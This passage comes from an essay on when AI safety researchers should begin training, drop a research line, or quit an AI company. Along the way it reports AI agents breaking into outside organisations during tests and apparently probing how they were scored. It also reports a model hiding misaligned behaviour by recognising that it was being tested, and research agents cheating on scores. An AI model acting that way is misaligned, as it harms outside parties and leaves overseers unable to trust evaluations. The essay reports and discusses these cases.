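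The engineer can also shorten his training. If he studies in the evenings until he is one year from being useful, the perfect sign becomes worth 5.4 units, minus whatever he loses by studying. Then he can wait for strong evidence and still be useful in time. This may be the most practical option for someone who can't bring themselves to change careers on a 40% credence.

### The alarm that someone withdrew

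The engineer would lose three years of his own time to a false alarm, and a public false alarm would also use up other people's time and credibility. In April 2022, after a week of impressive AI papers, a writer on the rationalist forum LessWrong called on the leaders of effective altruism to raise the alarm. The writer saw a more than 30% chance that AI systems would reach extremely dangerous levels of capability within three to seven years, and proposed persuading AI experts en masse and getting restrictions on the use of computing power. The writer also claimed that crying wolf was not a danger, because AI's effects on society would be obvious within three years anyway.

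Many commenters shared the worry but disagreed with the conclusion. One, who knew some of the movement's leaders, feared that the movement would lose credibility by campaigning without a plan, and perhaps also lose its ability to think carefully. Another expected governments to respond with hasty, badly aimed bans and to shift power from researchers to agencies that effective altruists couldn't control. Another concern was that people would come to believe that AI would soon be very powerful, but not that it was hard to control, and would hurry to build it.

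The strongest objection was that the post named no event that could show it was wrong. Predicting large effects on society is a much weaker claim than predicting a 30% chance of catastrophe, and a forecaster who predicts only the effects can always claim to have been roughly right. The bet that Matthew Barnett conceded in 2023 began as a reply to this post and included the kind of milestones the post lacked.

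Within days the writer described the post as "rash and ill-conceived" and without clear goals. The writer stood by the probabilities and withdrew only the claim that leaders should sound an alarm, because an alarm was unlikely to produce a careful, coordinated effort.

The retraction was reasonable, and the forecast has held up better than the plan. The forecast covers April 2025 to April 2029, and OpenAI has already rated one model critical for cyber capabilities. A commenter who returned a year later thought the alarm had been justified even though the plan wouldn't have helped. A 30% chance of great danger within seven years may be enough for one person to begin training, but anyone asking a whole movement to change direction should also be able to say what it would do next.

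### What happened in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

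The companies did react. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for placing outside evaluators in AI companies and for coordination on the speed of progress. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. Later that month OpenAI announced a wider pause, covering its most capable models, until it was confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). The pause can't have delayed OpenAI's releases for long, because by mid-November Zvi was listing GPT-6.2 Astra among its recent models.

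Governments did less. The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*, 2026). Six American companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. At about the same time, President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI.

Some of this counts against Yudkowsky, who predicted that the heads of major AI groups would still be writing articles about the folly of worrying when AGI was almost ready. Two of the most prominent have instead said publicly that the industry should pace itself. The twentyfold rise in applications to MATS suggests that concern had also been growing for years before July. Those applicants didn't need an alarm, and their numbers grew roughly as Grace describes.

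But his central claim, that no sign short of AGI would convince everyone, has held up. Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). People could disagree even about what the break-in at Hugging Face showed. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. One person could take that as evidence that companies can't control their systems, and another as evidence that the test was badly designed.

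This supports Yudkowsky only modestly, because hardly anything convinces everyone, so his claim would have held in almost any year. His stronger claim was that people would remain about as uncertain as they were in 2017 until very shortly before AGI. That looks wrong if AGI is still a decade away, but if it arrives in 2027, the change of mood in 2026 will have come about as late as he expected.

Someone who needs three years of training and took the July 2026 break-in as their signal to start will be ready in July 2029. That is sixteen months after March 2028, the date by which OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). If the same person had started in April 2022 because of a post that its writer soon withdrew, they would have finished training fifteen months before the break-in.

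## Stopping or changing a line of research

Once a researcher has started a project, she can get much of the evidence about it from the work itself. How soon she gets it depends on which part she does first.

### Doing the riskiest step first

Suppose a project has two steps and is worthless unless both succeed. Step A, building a large dataset, takes 10 weeks and has a 90% chance of success. Step B, getting a new training method to work, takes 2 weeks and has a 40% chance. A researcher who starts with A because she knows how to do it may spend 10 weeks on the dataset before finding that B fails. In *Research as a stochastic decision process*, the machine learning researcher Steinhardt (2018) writes that he used to do the easy parts first. He would often finish them, find a fundamental obstacle in the hard part, and have to scrap the whole plan.

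If she starts with A, she spends 10 weeks on it and then, 90% of the time, another 2 weeks on B, for an average of 11.8 weeks. If she starts with B, she spends 2 weeks on it and then, 40% of the time, another 10 on A, for an average of 6 weeks. The project has a 36% chance of success in either order. If she replaces each failed project with a similar one, she will need about 33 weeks per success starting with A, and about 17 starting with B.

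Steinhardt's rule is to start with the step that is most informative per unit of time. This is often not the hardest step. For example, it may be better to do a two-day check before a step that will probably fail but takes a year to try. One of his measures assumes that failure occurs at a constant rate during a step. A step that takes t weeks and succeeds with probability p then has a failure rate of −ln(p)/t. This is about 0.01 per week for A and 0.46 for B, so B should come first.

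She can often make the risky step smaller still. Before building a dataset, she could download a few thousand examples and read some. Before building a difficult component, she could substitute a version given information it wouldn't normally have, such as the test answers, to see how well the whole system could possibly perform. If even that isn't good enough, she can drop the project without building the component. Steinhardt says he made little progress for over a year before he adopted these habits, and afterwards finished a project about every four months, though he partly credits other changes.

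Starting with B also gives her most of a stop trigger. The observation is whether the new method works, the date is the end of week two, and the action is to drop the project if it doesn't. She only has to add a threshold, such as beating the standard method by a certain margin on a small test. If she has to stop, she will have lost two weeks instead of twelve, which should make stopping easier, given how readily people persist with failing projects.

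But one failed attempt may be only weak evidence against the idea. Steinhardt warns that an experiment may cover only a tiny fraction of the ways to carry out an idea, and that losing enthusiasm for an approach does not rule it out. Step B's 40% chance of success could reflect very different beliefs. Suppose she thinks the idea has a 50% chance of being workable, and that a two-week attempt at a workable idea succeeds 80% of the time. After one failure, the chance that the idea is workable falls to 17%, and a second attempt has only a 13% chance of success. Now suppose she thinks the idea has an 80% chance of being workable, but that a two-week attempt at a workable idea succeeds only half the time. After one failure, the idea is still 67% likely to be workable, and a second attempt has a 33% chance of success, nearly as high as the first. She should probably stop in the first case and try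 again in the second. So before starting, she needs to estimate how often a workable idea would fail her test.

### Google DeepMind tests sparse autoencoders

An *interpretability* team at Google DeepMind, which studies what happens inside neural networks, faced this problem with a whole line of research. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which are hard for people to read. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that learns to rebuild each list from a few items in a large dictionary. Researchers hoped each item, called a latent, would correspond to a concept people could understand. They might then be able to tell, for instance, whether a model was only pretending to be aligned.

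Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check the latents against. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the DeepMind team described a more practical test. They reasoned that if SAEs were going to be useful for ambitious purposes, they should already make something new possible. They chose to test SAEs on detecting harmful requests, including those disguised by *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training.

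The usual tool for this is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations. The team predicted that a probe restricted to a few SAE latents would do better on unfamiliar jailbreaks, because it would be less able to learn accidental patterns in the training data. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, some with jailbreaks the probes had never seen. They also included harmless requests that looked dangerous, such as asking for synonyms of the words in a harmful prompt.

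The score was the chance that a probe would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe using a single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data. A probe using about 20 latents could, and it did well on familiar prompts, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones, where the team had expected it to do better. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The SAE had lost some of the relevant information, since linear probes trained on its reconstructed activations scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the unfamiliar prompts.

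The team decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority for now. It kept SAEs as a tool and said others should still work on them, but speculated that the field had invested too much in them.

The team itself raised the most obvious objection, that this was only one task. Harmful intent may be a vague concept that depends on the values of whoever labels the prompts, so even a perfect SAE might have no small set of latents for it. The team had also used SAEs to clean the data, and had found through a latent for question marks that only the harmless prompts included questions. Removing such clues helped the linear probe too, which made the comparison somewhat unfair to SAEs. In hindsight, the team was much less sure that an ideal SAE should have beaten the probe.

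For these reasons Smith and colleagues called the results "disheartening" but insufficient on their own to justify the change. They also relied on other groups' poor results with SAEs, including attempts to remove knowledge from models and to steer their behaviour. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that, in probing, simple methods could match SAEs even at some tasks where SAEs had looked promising, such as spotting poor data. That paper is less independent than it looks, because two of its five authors also co-wrote the DeepMind post. Still, the combined results seem enough to justify lowering the priority of SAE research, since that decision is easy to reverse.

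The team had a prediction and a fair test, but its post mentions no advance rule for what result would end the work. Either result could have justified more work on SAEs, since good performance would have suggested that the technique deserved refinement, and poor performance would have left the team with a test for measuring future improvements. The team deserves credit for changing course anyway. A stop trigger would have needed one more sentence, such as "if SAEs lose to the simplest method on three of these four tasks by March, half of us will move to other projects".

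### What the team did next

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, describes a larger change. The team had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks and now chose problems that it thought mattered for making AGI go well. It measured progress with *proxy tasks*, tests on today's models that stand in for the real goal. The team considered a proxy task good enough if success at it would convince them that they had made progress.

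The team thought it should have done this earlier. It had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs rebuilt activations from a few latents, without knowing how accurate they had to be to be useful. It now recommends trying the simplest methods first and setting a time limit on open-ended exploration. Its own limit is two weeks, after which a researcher looks for a proxy task that could validate the findings and moves on if there isn't one. This sets a date for deciding whether to stop, but an optimistic researcher will usually be able to think of some task and keep going.

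In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests because it had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers partly suppressed this recognition by altering the model's activations, it showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. They worked out what to alter by comparing a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better. The DeepMind team still considers SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, such as a hidden goal.

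A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that almost nobody can say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had invented them. This is a real drawback of stopping early, but the examples come only from successes. Newton also spent years on alchemy, and a two-week limit would have saved him most of that time. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a related criticism, that judging interpretability by its scores against simpler methods keeps whichever method scores best, even if it explains nothing. That seems right for tasks like detecting harmful prompts, but less convincing for tasks that test understanding directly, such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model.

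Evidence from 2026 supports the decision about SAEs as they now exist. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. In the paper's version for ICML, a machine learning conference, three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. An SAE can therefore rebuild activations fairly well and still miss nearly all the concepts researchers want, which makes reconstruction a seriously flawed measure of progress.

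None of this rules out a better design. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the probing paper's two lead authors, says it is reasonable to continue with a more ambitious version of SAEs if one has a promising direction. A researcher who continues could decide in advance to stop if her new design still recovers less than, say, 30% of the true features in the artificial test after six months.

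### MIRI turns to public communication

MIRI, where Shlegeris worked when he wrote his 2019 list, made a bigger change for reasons that are harder to measure. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI announced that it was prioritizing policy, communications and technical governance research over technical alignment research. It now aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, because it believed that nothing less would prevent human extinction.

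MIRI campaigned bluntly because it expected politicians, who usually compromise, to pass strong enough laws only if they really understood the danger. It also thought many people at other organisations privately agreed with it but said something weaker in public, which left room for a candid group. Meanwhile, AI companies were still building more powerful systems.

The strategy doesn't mention any condition, set beforehand, under which MIRI would stop putting technical research first. It also doesn't name a result that would lead MIRI to return to that research, though it says MIRI wants people to build superhuman systems once they know how to do so safely. MIRI promises to "update our strategy as we learn" but doesn't say what it would need to learn. These omissions don't make the change a mistake, but they leave outsiders with little to check it against.

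MIRI may have found it hard to write conditions for stopping or changing its research. One commenter complained that its researchers rarely predict anything that would happen before the catastrophe, so nobody can test their theory in time. Another replied that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it, just as the climate in 2100 is easier to predict than the weather in two months. A third pointed out that anyone who forecasts the climate for 2100 also has expectations for 2040 and 2070. The third commenter's argument is stronger, at least for someone choosing what to work on, because if a theory predicts nothing before the end, no observation can give a person who believes it a reason to stop.

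MIRI could still have set triggers about its own work, which it can observe more easily than how close superintelligence is. It might have decided to end a research programme if it had not produced a particular theorem by a particular year. For the new campaign, it could decide to reconsider its blunt approach if fewer than a chosen number of legislators publicly support a halt by a certain date.

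### When AI does the research better

Two studies from the summer of 2026 suggest that it won't be obvious when humans have lost their comparative advantage at safety research, though Shlegeris expected it to be pretty obvious.

The first is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, in which Chen, Wen and Kirchner used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to run automated alignment researchers. In each run, five AI agents worked for up to 48 hours on one of ten problems, such as deception or sycophancy, in a small language model. They proposed training methods, tried them and shared their results. On all ten problems, the best-scoring method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen.

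For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the problems. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass the human ideas. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers cost $150 an hour.

This overstates the agents' lead, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Unlike the people, the agents could see how their ideas performed and improve them. Their score was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which must have been lucky. The agents' methods made the models worse at following instructions on all ten problems. On five of them the drop was about 10 to 12 percentage points, which was too small to fail the study's check. Even so, a researcher who works on improving scores on established safety tests should be worried about her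 job.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave an agent six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each one. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers scored the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6 overall, both clear rejections.

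The agents were poor at deciding when to stop or change a line of research. Within ten hours, they gave up their most ambitious aims on the basis of small or artificial datasets, and they never fundamentally changed direction after that. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats and carried on. They finished with more than half their budget unspent.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But bias is unlikely to explain such low scores, and a second system, based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways on one of the questions.

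Both studies used Claude Opus 4.8 for their main results, so a difference between models can't explain the contrast. The most likely explanation is that Chen and colleagues' agents could check every idea against a score within hours, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to judge the quality of their research for themselves. AI could therefore be better than people at one safety researcher's work but not at another's. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so either result may already be out of date.

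### A test for one researcher

A researcher deciding whether to stop needs to know whether her involvement improves the work, which is a different question from whether AI is better than people. Chen and colleagues came close to testing this. They started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups performed about equally well. But the human contributed only a single written idea at the start. A person who could step in on the second day and tell an agent to abandon a dead end might add much more, especially on questions like those Kirgis and colleagues used.

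She could run the comparison on her next six small projects. For each one, agents work on the question alone, and she works on it separately with identical agents and the same compute budget. Two colleagues who know the subject compare the results without knowing which is which. Her trigger fires if they prefer the agents' version at least three times out of six and consider those versions worth publishing.

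If her involvement makes no difference, the agents should win at least three of the six comparisons about 66% of the time. If it helps enough that the judges would prefer her version four times in five, the agents will win three or more only about 10% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 6.6, so three or more wins for the agents would raise someone's confidence that she adds nothing from 50% to 87%. These figures ignore the requirement that the work be publishable, which makes the trigger harder to meet. Six two-week projects would take about three months, short enough that the models might not change completely before she finishes.

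Her colleagues also have to be able to recognise good work. In experimental research they can rerun the code, and they should, because Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by retraining the same model to get a higher score by chance. In more philosophical work, such as deciding what it would mean for a superintelligent system to be aligned, a persuasive wrong answer might win all six comparisons. For that work, she would do better to decide at a review date than to rely on this trigger.

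For most researchers, this trigger would be a reason to switch to other work within AI safety rather than leave the field. Chen and colleagues expect people to keep choosing and building the tests that agents work towards, and they point out that some dangerous failures have no test yet because they are new or rare.

A student can't use the same test, because what matters to her is how good AI will be when she finishes training. Suppose she and an experienced researcher both think there is a 25% chance each year that AI will make their kind of work worthless, if it hasn't already. Counting only complete years before that happens, the researcher can expect three more useful years. The student can expect about 1.3 if she needs three years of training. If she can become useful after one year, perhaps by learning on the job with AI tools, she can expect 2.25.

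## Deciding in advance when to leave an AI company

A researcher who leaves an AI company may lose her salary and her colleagues, which she would usually keep if she only dropped a project. While she works there, both can affect how she judges the company.

### How the job changes the judge

Money is the most obvious influence. Anthropic staff must stay six months before any of their shares vest, or become theirs to keep. Jacob Coxon left after four months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Many people would understandably have waited the other two. But where shares vest in instalments, the next one is always a few months away. William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, writes that departing staff there received agreements under which they could lose even vested equity worth millions of dollars if they criticised the company. OpenAI began to undo these agreements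 only after they became public.

Familiarity can also make a warning sign seem normal. Coxon told Axios that AI models knowing when they are being tested used to be science fiction and is now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Someone listing alarming signs in 2020 might well have included that one, but after seeing it every day for a year, they might no longer find it alarming. Coxon's daily exposure, however, was part of what led him to quit.

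80,000 Hours warns that most colleagues will be sincere when they praise the company's work, but that companies tend to hire people who already believe in it. Colleagues may also change a newcomer's mind with good arguments, and it is hard for the newcomer to tell being persuaded from wanting to fit in. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote when he resigned in February 2026 that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises* reports that he had seen this "within myself" as well as in the organisation.

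These are anecdotes, and they probably miss the worst cases, because people whose judgment has slipped without their noticing don't write about it.

### Advice for people who join

In 2024, 80,000 Hours revised its overall view of working at a leading AI company, which it sums up as "it's complicated". It thinks some safety, security and governance jobs there are among the best ways to reduce the risk from AI, because staff get stronger models, more computing power and better collaborators. It advises against most other jobs there, which mainly speed up AI development, unless the applicant has great confidence in the company's leadership.

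People who do join should keep friends and savings outside the company, be ready to quit, and watch for changes to their role, since 80,000 Hours has heard of companies nudging applicants for safety jobs towards other work. This advice helps people stay able to leave, but it doesn't name an event that should make them leave, so someone could follow all of it and never conclude that it was time to go.

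Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks nobody should take these jobs. In Shapira's *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she accuses respected figures in AI safety of "selling out". The commenter who proposed yellow and red lines found two claims behind her argument, that people underestimate how much money, power and prestige will change their beliefs, and that they overestimate how much they will influence their colleagues compared with how much their colleagues will influence them. The commenter suspected that almost everyone expects to influence others more than others influence them, though they can't all be right. The commenter also thought it possible that no precaution works.

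That criticism goes too far when an outsider can check whether a line has been crossed. If an employee has written that she will leave when her company sells a certain product to a certain customer, a friend can tell her that the sale has happened, whatever she now thinks of the company. But the friend can't make her go, and she can still persuade herself that the line was a mistake. The critics are right that a written line helps her notice that it has been crossed much more than it helps her leave.

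### Hard lines and soft lines

In an interview quoted in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Demis Hassabis says it isn't realistic to set fixed lines years ahead because "you'll probably draw the lines in the wrong places". After failing to negotiate a separate governance structure for DeepMind, he concluded that it was better to earn trust inside Google and have a say in decisions. Alexander Turner replies that anyone in that position will face the same pressure when a crisis comes, and will also have shares and friendships to protect.

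A hard line that commits someone to leaving can work for contracts, product releases and policy changes, because they happen on particular days and leave documents behind. A softer line that requires a serious review is better suited to a slow loss of trust, which can't be tied to a particular day.

Saunders lists some warning signs of this slower kind. An employee may find that the company withholds information or power from her, or that nobody corrects bad decisions or seriously considers alternatives. She may no longer trust the people in charge to behave responsibly. He thinks the safest default in that situation is to leave. This default is the most useful part of his list because it requires her to find a reason to stay, while an ordinary career review assumes she will stay.

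The signs still need more specific wording. "I am being kept in the dark" could become "I learn of a major decision about safety or military use from outside the company before my employer tells staff". Turner learned of Google's Pentagon deal one night from a group chat, and says that Google never announced it internally. Under the new wording, this would have counted as a sign that same night.

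An employee could decide in advance that some events would make her resign and others would make her reconsider. She might resolve to resign within 30 days if the company releases a model that its own safety policy forbids it to release. If she learns of a major company decision from the press, she might instead take a week off, talk to two people who don't work in AI, and try to write down why she is staying, then leave if she can't give a reason.

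### A statement every six months

Lovkush suggested the six-monthly statement because published red lines might become a "checkbox exercise", but conceded that people could copy and paste the statement too. However, anyone who did that without reflecting would be lying, which most people would rather avoid, whereas someone can honestly publish red lines and later change their mind.

As Lovkush and the Anthropic researcher talked at the party, the idea became a proposal for a private conversation every six months to help the researcher explore their own views. The researcher thought this would feel like an inquisition, so Lovkush offered to hold it one-to-one, on the researcher's terms. The researcher started to ask how Lovkush would feel about having such a conversation about the big things in life, but stopped halfway because Lovkush would obviously find it useful. They parted without exchanging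 contact details. Lovkush inferred that part of the researcher believed they should quit. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a conversation that Lovkush admits to remembering badly.

A dated statement forces a decision on someone who would otherwise drift, and other people can see when one is missing. But "I have decided to stay" doesn't show what would have changed the answer. The person could fix much of this by adding a sentence that names the event in the past six months that came closest to making her leave. After three years she would have six such sentences, and if she no longer mentions the kinds of things that nearly made her resign in the first year, a friend could ask her why.

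### What people had said before they left

Among the people who recently left AI companies, Jeff Dean had made the clearest public commitment, but it is also the hardest to interpret. In 2018 Dean, now Google's former chief scientist, signed a pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Hassabis signed it too. When Google let the Pentagon use its AI for any lawful purpose in April 2026, Turner thought the pledge logically required Dean to quit. Dean stayed until August, then left with three colleagues to found a company. He indicated that he would have more freedom to pursue scientific discoveries outside a public company, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

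Turner credits Dean with honouring the pledge, but admits that no public information links his departure to the deal. That seems generous, given the three-month delay and the different reason. But Dean could have argued that staying didn't break the pledge. Its text doesn't mention resigning, or say whether selling a general-purpose model without binding restrictions counts as supporting weapons. Turner thinks signers in this position have three honest options: explain why staying is consistent with the pledge, say that they no longer hold it, or quit. Anyone writing a line could add a rule that they must do one of these three things rather than say nothing.

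Turner had openly opposed the deal for two months, but he doesn't describe deciding in advance what would make him leave. He started thinking about leaving in February, when he judged that Google would probably sign. After it did, he found he "just couldn't do any more work", though he thinks he would otherwise have stayed only a few more months. René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security, explained his departure in a farewell note in June, complaining that nobody inside Google was debating or communicating such decisions (Business Today, 2026). Over 600 employees had signed a letter against classified contracts, but when *Why I left Google DeepMind* came out, Turner knew of nobody besides Mayrhofer and himself who had left over the deal.

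Saunders came closer to deciding in advance. He began working out his principles at OpenAI while staff were discussing its Preparedness Framework. The framework's first draft didn't say whether OpenAI would release a model it knew to be at the "critical" level of danger, and a senior executive asked whether people couldn't imagine wanting to release one. But Saunders published his principles only after leaving, and he says he resigned when his discomfort became too great. Some of his warning signs probably describe what had already happened to him.

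Other safety staff left OpenAI in spring 2024, complaining of a lack of support. OpenAI had publicly promised their team 20% of its computing power, but the team reportedly didn't get it. Because the promise included a number, breaking it would have made a good trigger for leaving. 80,000 Hours' account of the episode doesn't mention anyone using it as one.

In February 2026 Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in a newspaper essay. She feared that advertising based on what users confide to ChatGPT would tempt the company to manipulate them, according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*. Sharma left Anthropic the same week without specifying why, according to Entrepreneur's *Researchers Leave OpenAI, Anthropic With Dire Warnings* (2026). Neither report mentions either of them deciding in advance what would make them leave.

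Press accounts don't mention one for Coxon either. He told Axios that his breaking point was the combination of models becoming harder to monitor and the pressure to win. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but he feared that racing would eventually force it to cut corners. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stresses that he considered the companies' safety work real but inadequate to that pressure. He would therefore have needed a red line about the state of the whole industry, since one about Anthropic's conduct would not have been crossed.

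In nearly all these cases, the public heard the reasons only afterwards. That is weak evidence against setting conditions for leaving in advance, because some of these people may have set them privately, and an employee whose conditions haven't been met has nothing to announce.

### What staying can achieve

People who stay sometimes change what a company does. Saunders and several colleagues argued that OpenAI should promise not to release its most dangerous models unless it could first reduce the risk, and OpenAI made the promise. At Google, Turner persuaded Dean and others to sign a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. According to the New York Times, the brief added to some officials' doubts about relying on Google. Google also withdrew from a $100 million drone-swarm contest after an internal ethics review.

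These gains were limited. Google signed the Pentagon deal anyway, with no binding restrictions on weapons or surveillance. Many or all of the people who had argued for OpenAI's promise later left, leaving fewer people to notice if the company weakened it.

Staff can also speak out without resigning. After Coxon's announcement, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader there, agreed that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026). Because Hubinger and Marks still worked at Anthropic, their support made Coxon much harder to dismiss as a disgruntled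 former employee.

Someone doing useful safety work may also be hard to replace. 80,000 Hours argues that people can't excuse harmful work by saying someone else would do it anyway, because a company that offers someone a job expects them to do it better than the next applicant. By the same reasoning, the company's safety work gets worse when a good safety researcher resigns.

An employee can use "I have influence here" to justify staying forever. Turner asks when a seat at the table would ever produce a binding concession, if it couldn't do so over the Pentagon deal. To guard against this, she could name in advance two decisions she expects to affect in the next year and what she hopes to get on each, and leave if she gets nothing on either. Stopping a bad proposal should count as getting something, but only if she wrote it down at the time.

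### A pledge to stop together

Many employees who want AI development to slow down think their own resignation wouldn't slow it. One Anthropic researcher who works on making models more capable wrote in an online discussion that they would probably quit if large fractions of staff at other companies felt the same way, but doubted that enough of them would act. But a single resignation can sometimes have an effect. Coxon's post had over 115 million views within days, and public attention to AI risk surged, although company chiefs' calls for a slowdown also contributed, as Hiscott and Hendrycks note in *AISN #81* (2026). Later posts like it will presumably get less attention.

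*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a way for employees to act only if enough others do. The organisers would first survey staff on which version of a pledge they would sign. Each signer would then promise to stop advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees of every leading company signed. The proposal leaves both numbers open. A website would check that signers work where they claim to and keep their names secret. It would publish how many had signed at each company, labelling the companies only by letters. Once every company had N signers, the site would publish the names and the signers would stop. They could take leave, walk out, or turn up and work only on safety.

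This trigger depends on other people's promises rather than on anything about AI, so signing can make sense even when quitting alone does not. Suppose an engineer would lose 5 units of good by quitting, mostly in influence, and would do 0.5 units of good by slowing her company slightly. Quitting alone would be a net loss of 4.5 units, but a joint halt would be worth 1,000. She thinks that if she signs, there is a 20% chance that the pledge will take effect, including a 1% chance that it would have been exactly one signature short without her. Signing then loses 5 units 20% of the time, or 1 unit on average, and brings about the halt 1% of the time, which is worth 10 units on average. She should sign, and would break even if the chance of her signature being decisive were only 0.1%. These figures are invented, and someone who thinks a halt would hand the lead to a more reckless company would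 replace the 1,000 with a negative number.

The pledge's biggest weakness is that it requires every company to reach N. The proposal's initial list has seven companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, where staff who joined a walkout might face worse than losing their jobs. If each company independently had a 50% chance of reaching N, the chance of all seven doing so would be less than 1%. Even at 90% each, it would be only 48%. The chances aren't really independent, because a rising count at one company would encourage people at the others. Leaving out the two Chinese companies would raise the figures to 3% and 59%, but some Western staff might then refuse to sign.

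A halt might also achieve less than its signers hope. One commenter estimated that the companies they trusted least were only two to five months behind, so a year-long pause would need xAI's staff to join. The commenter also suggested that progress might depend more on computing power than on researchers, and the proposal's author accepted that researchers may be running out of time to have a major effect. A Google researcher similarly told Fortune (2026) that headcount cuts due to automation had made it harder to mount the kind of internal protest that worked in 2018.

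The number of signers could also be the wrong measure. Turner thought Google wouldn't care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but might give way to a few people it couldn't replace. He also thought large coalitions were fragile. If a company offers the most senior members $15 million each to stay and a few accept, the rest no longer know who is serious. Secrecy would protect signers from such offers only until the site published their names.

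Signers could lose their jobs, and those on an H-1B, a common US work visa, would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. They would also have to trust the website, and the author knows of no way to verify a work email address without some risk that the employer finds out.

Finally, the proposal lets people withdraw if their circumstances change. Since the counts are public, a nervous signer could watch the total approach N and withdraw the day before it got there. The organisers could stop accepting withdrawals once every company was close to the threshold, but they could not make anyone stop work. More than 1,300 employees of leading companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow AI development, so most of the American companies may have a few dozen employees willing to sign, although the letter did not commit anyone to losing pay.

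## Whether people act when the evidence arrives

Most people who left AI companies explained their reasons only afterwards, so outsiders can't check whether they acted as they had planned. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran this kind of check on beliefs. He asked experts beforehand how much an event should change their minds, then measured afterwards how much it had.

### Reputational bets

Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts for almost 20 years and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years' experience in their field. They might forecast whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election.

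In what Tetlock called a reputational bet, an expert first estimated the probability that their own view of a situation was right. They then estimated the probability of some event if their view was right, and if a rival view was right. The odds calculation used in the earlier examples then shows how much the event should change the expert's confidence in their view.

Suppose an expert is 80% confident in her view. She says that an event has an 80% chance of happening if she is right and a 20% chance if her rival is right, and then it doesn't happen. That outcome is four times as likely if her rival is right, so her 4-to-1 odds should become even, and her confidence should fall to 50%. If the event had happened, her confidence should have risen to 94%.

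Tetlock also placed his experts on a scale between two styles of thinking. "Hedgehogs" apply one big idea to everything, while "foxes" combine many smaller ideas and distrust grand theories. When events contradicted their predictions, foxes moved 59% of the prescribed distance on average and hedgehogs moved 19%. When events matched their predictions, foxes moved 60% of the distance and hedgehogs 80%, according to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's book, *Expert Political Judgment*. Applied to the invented expert, who starts at 80%, those averages give the following results.

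| | Confidence after a wrong forecast | Confidence after a right forecast |
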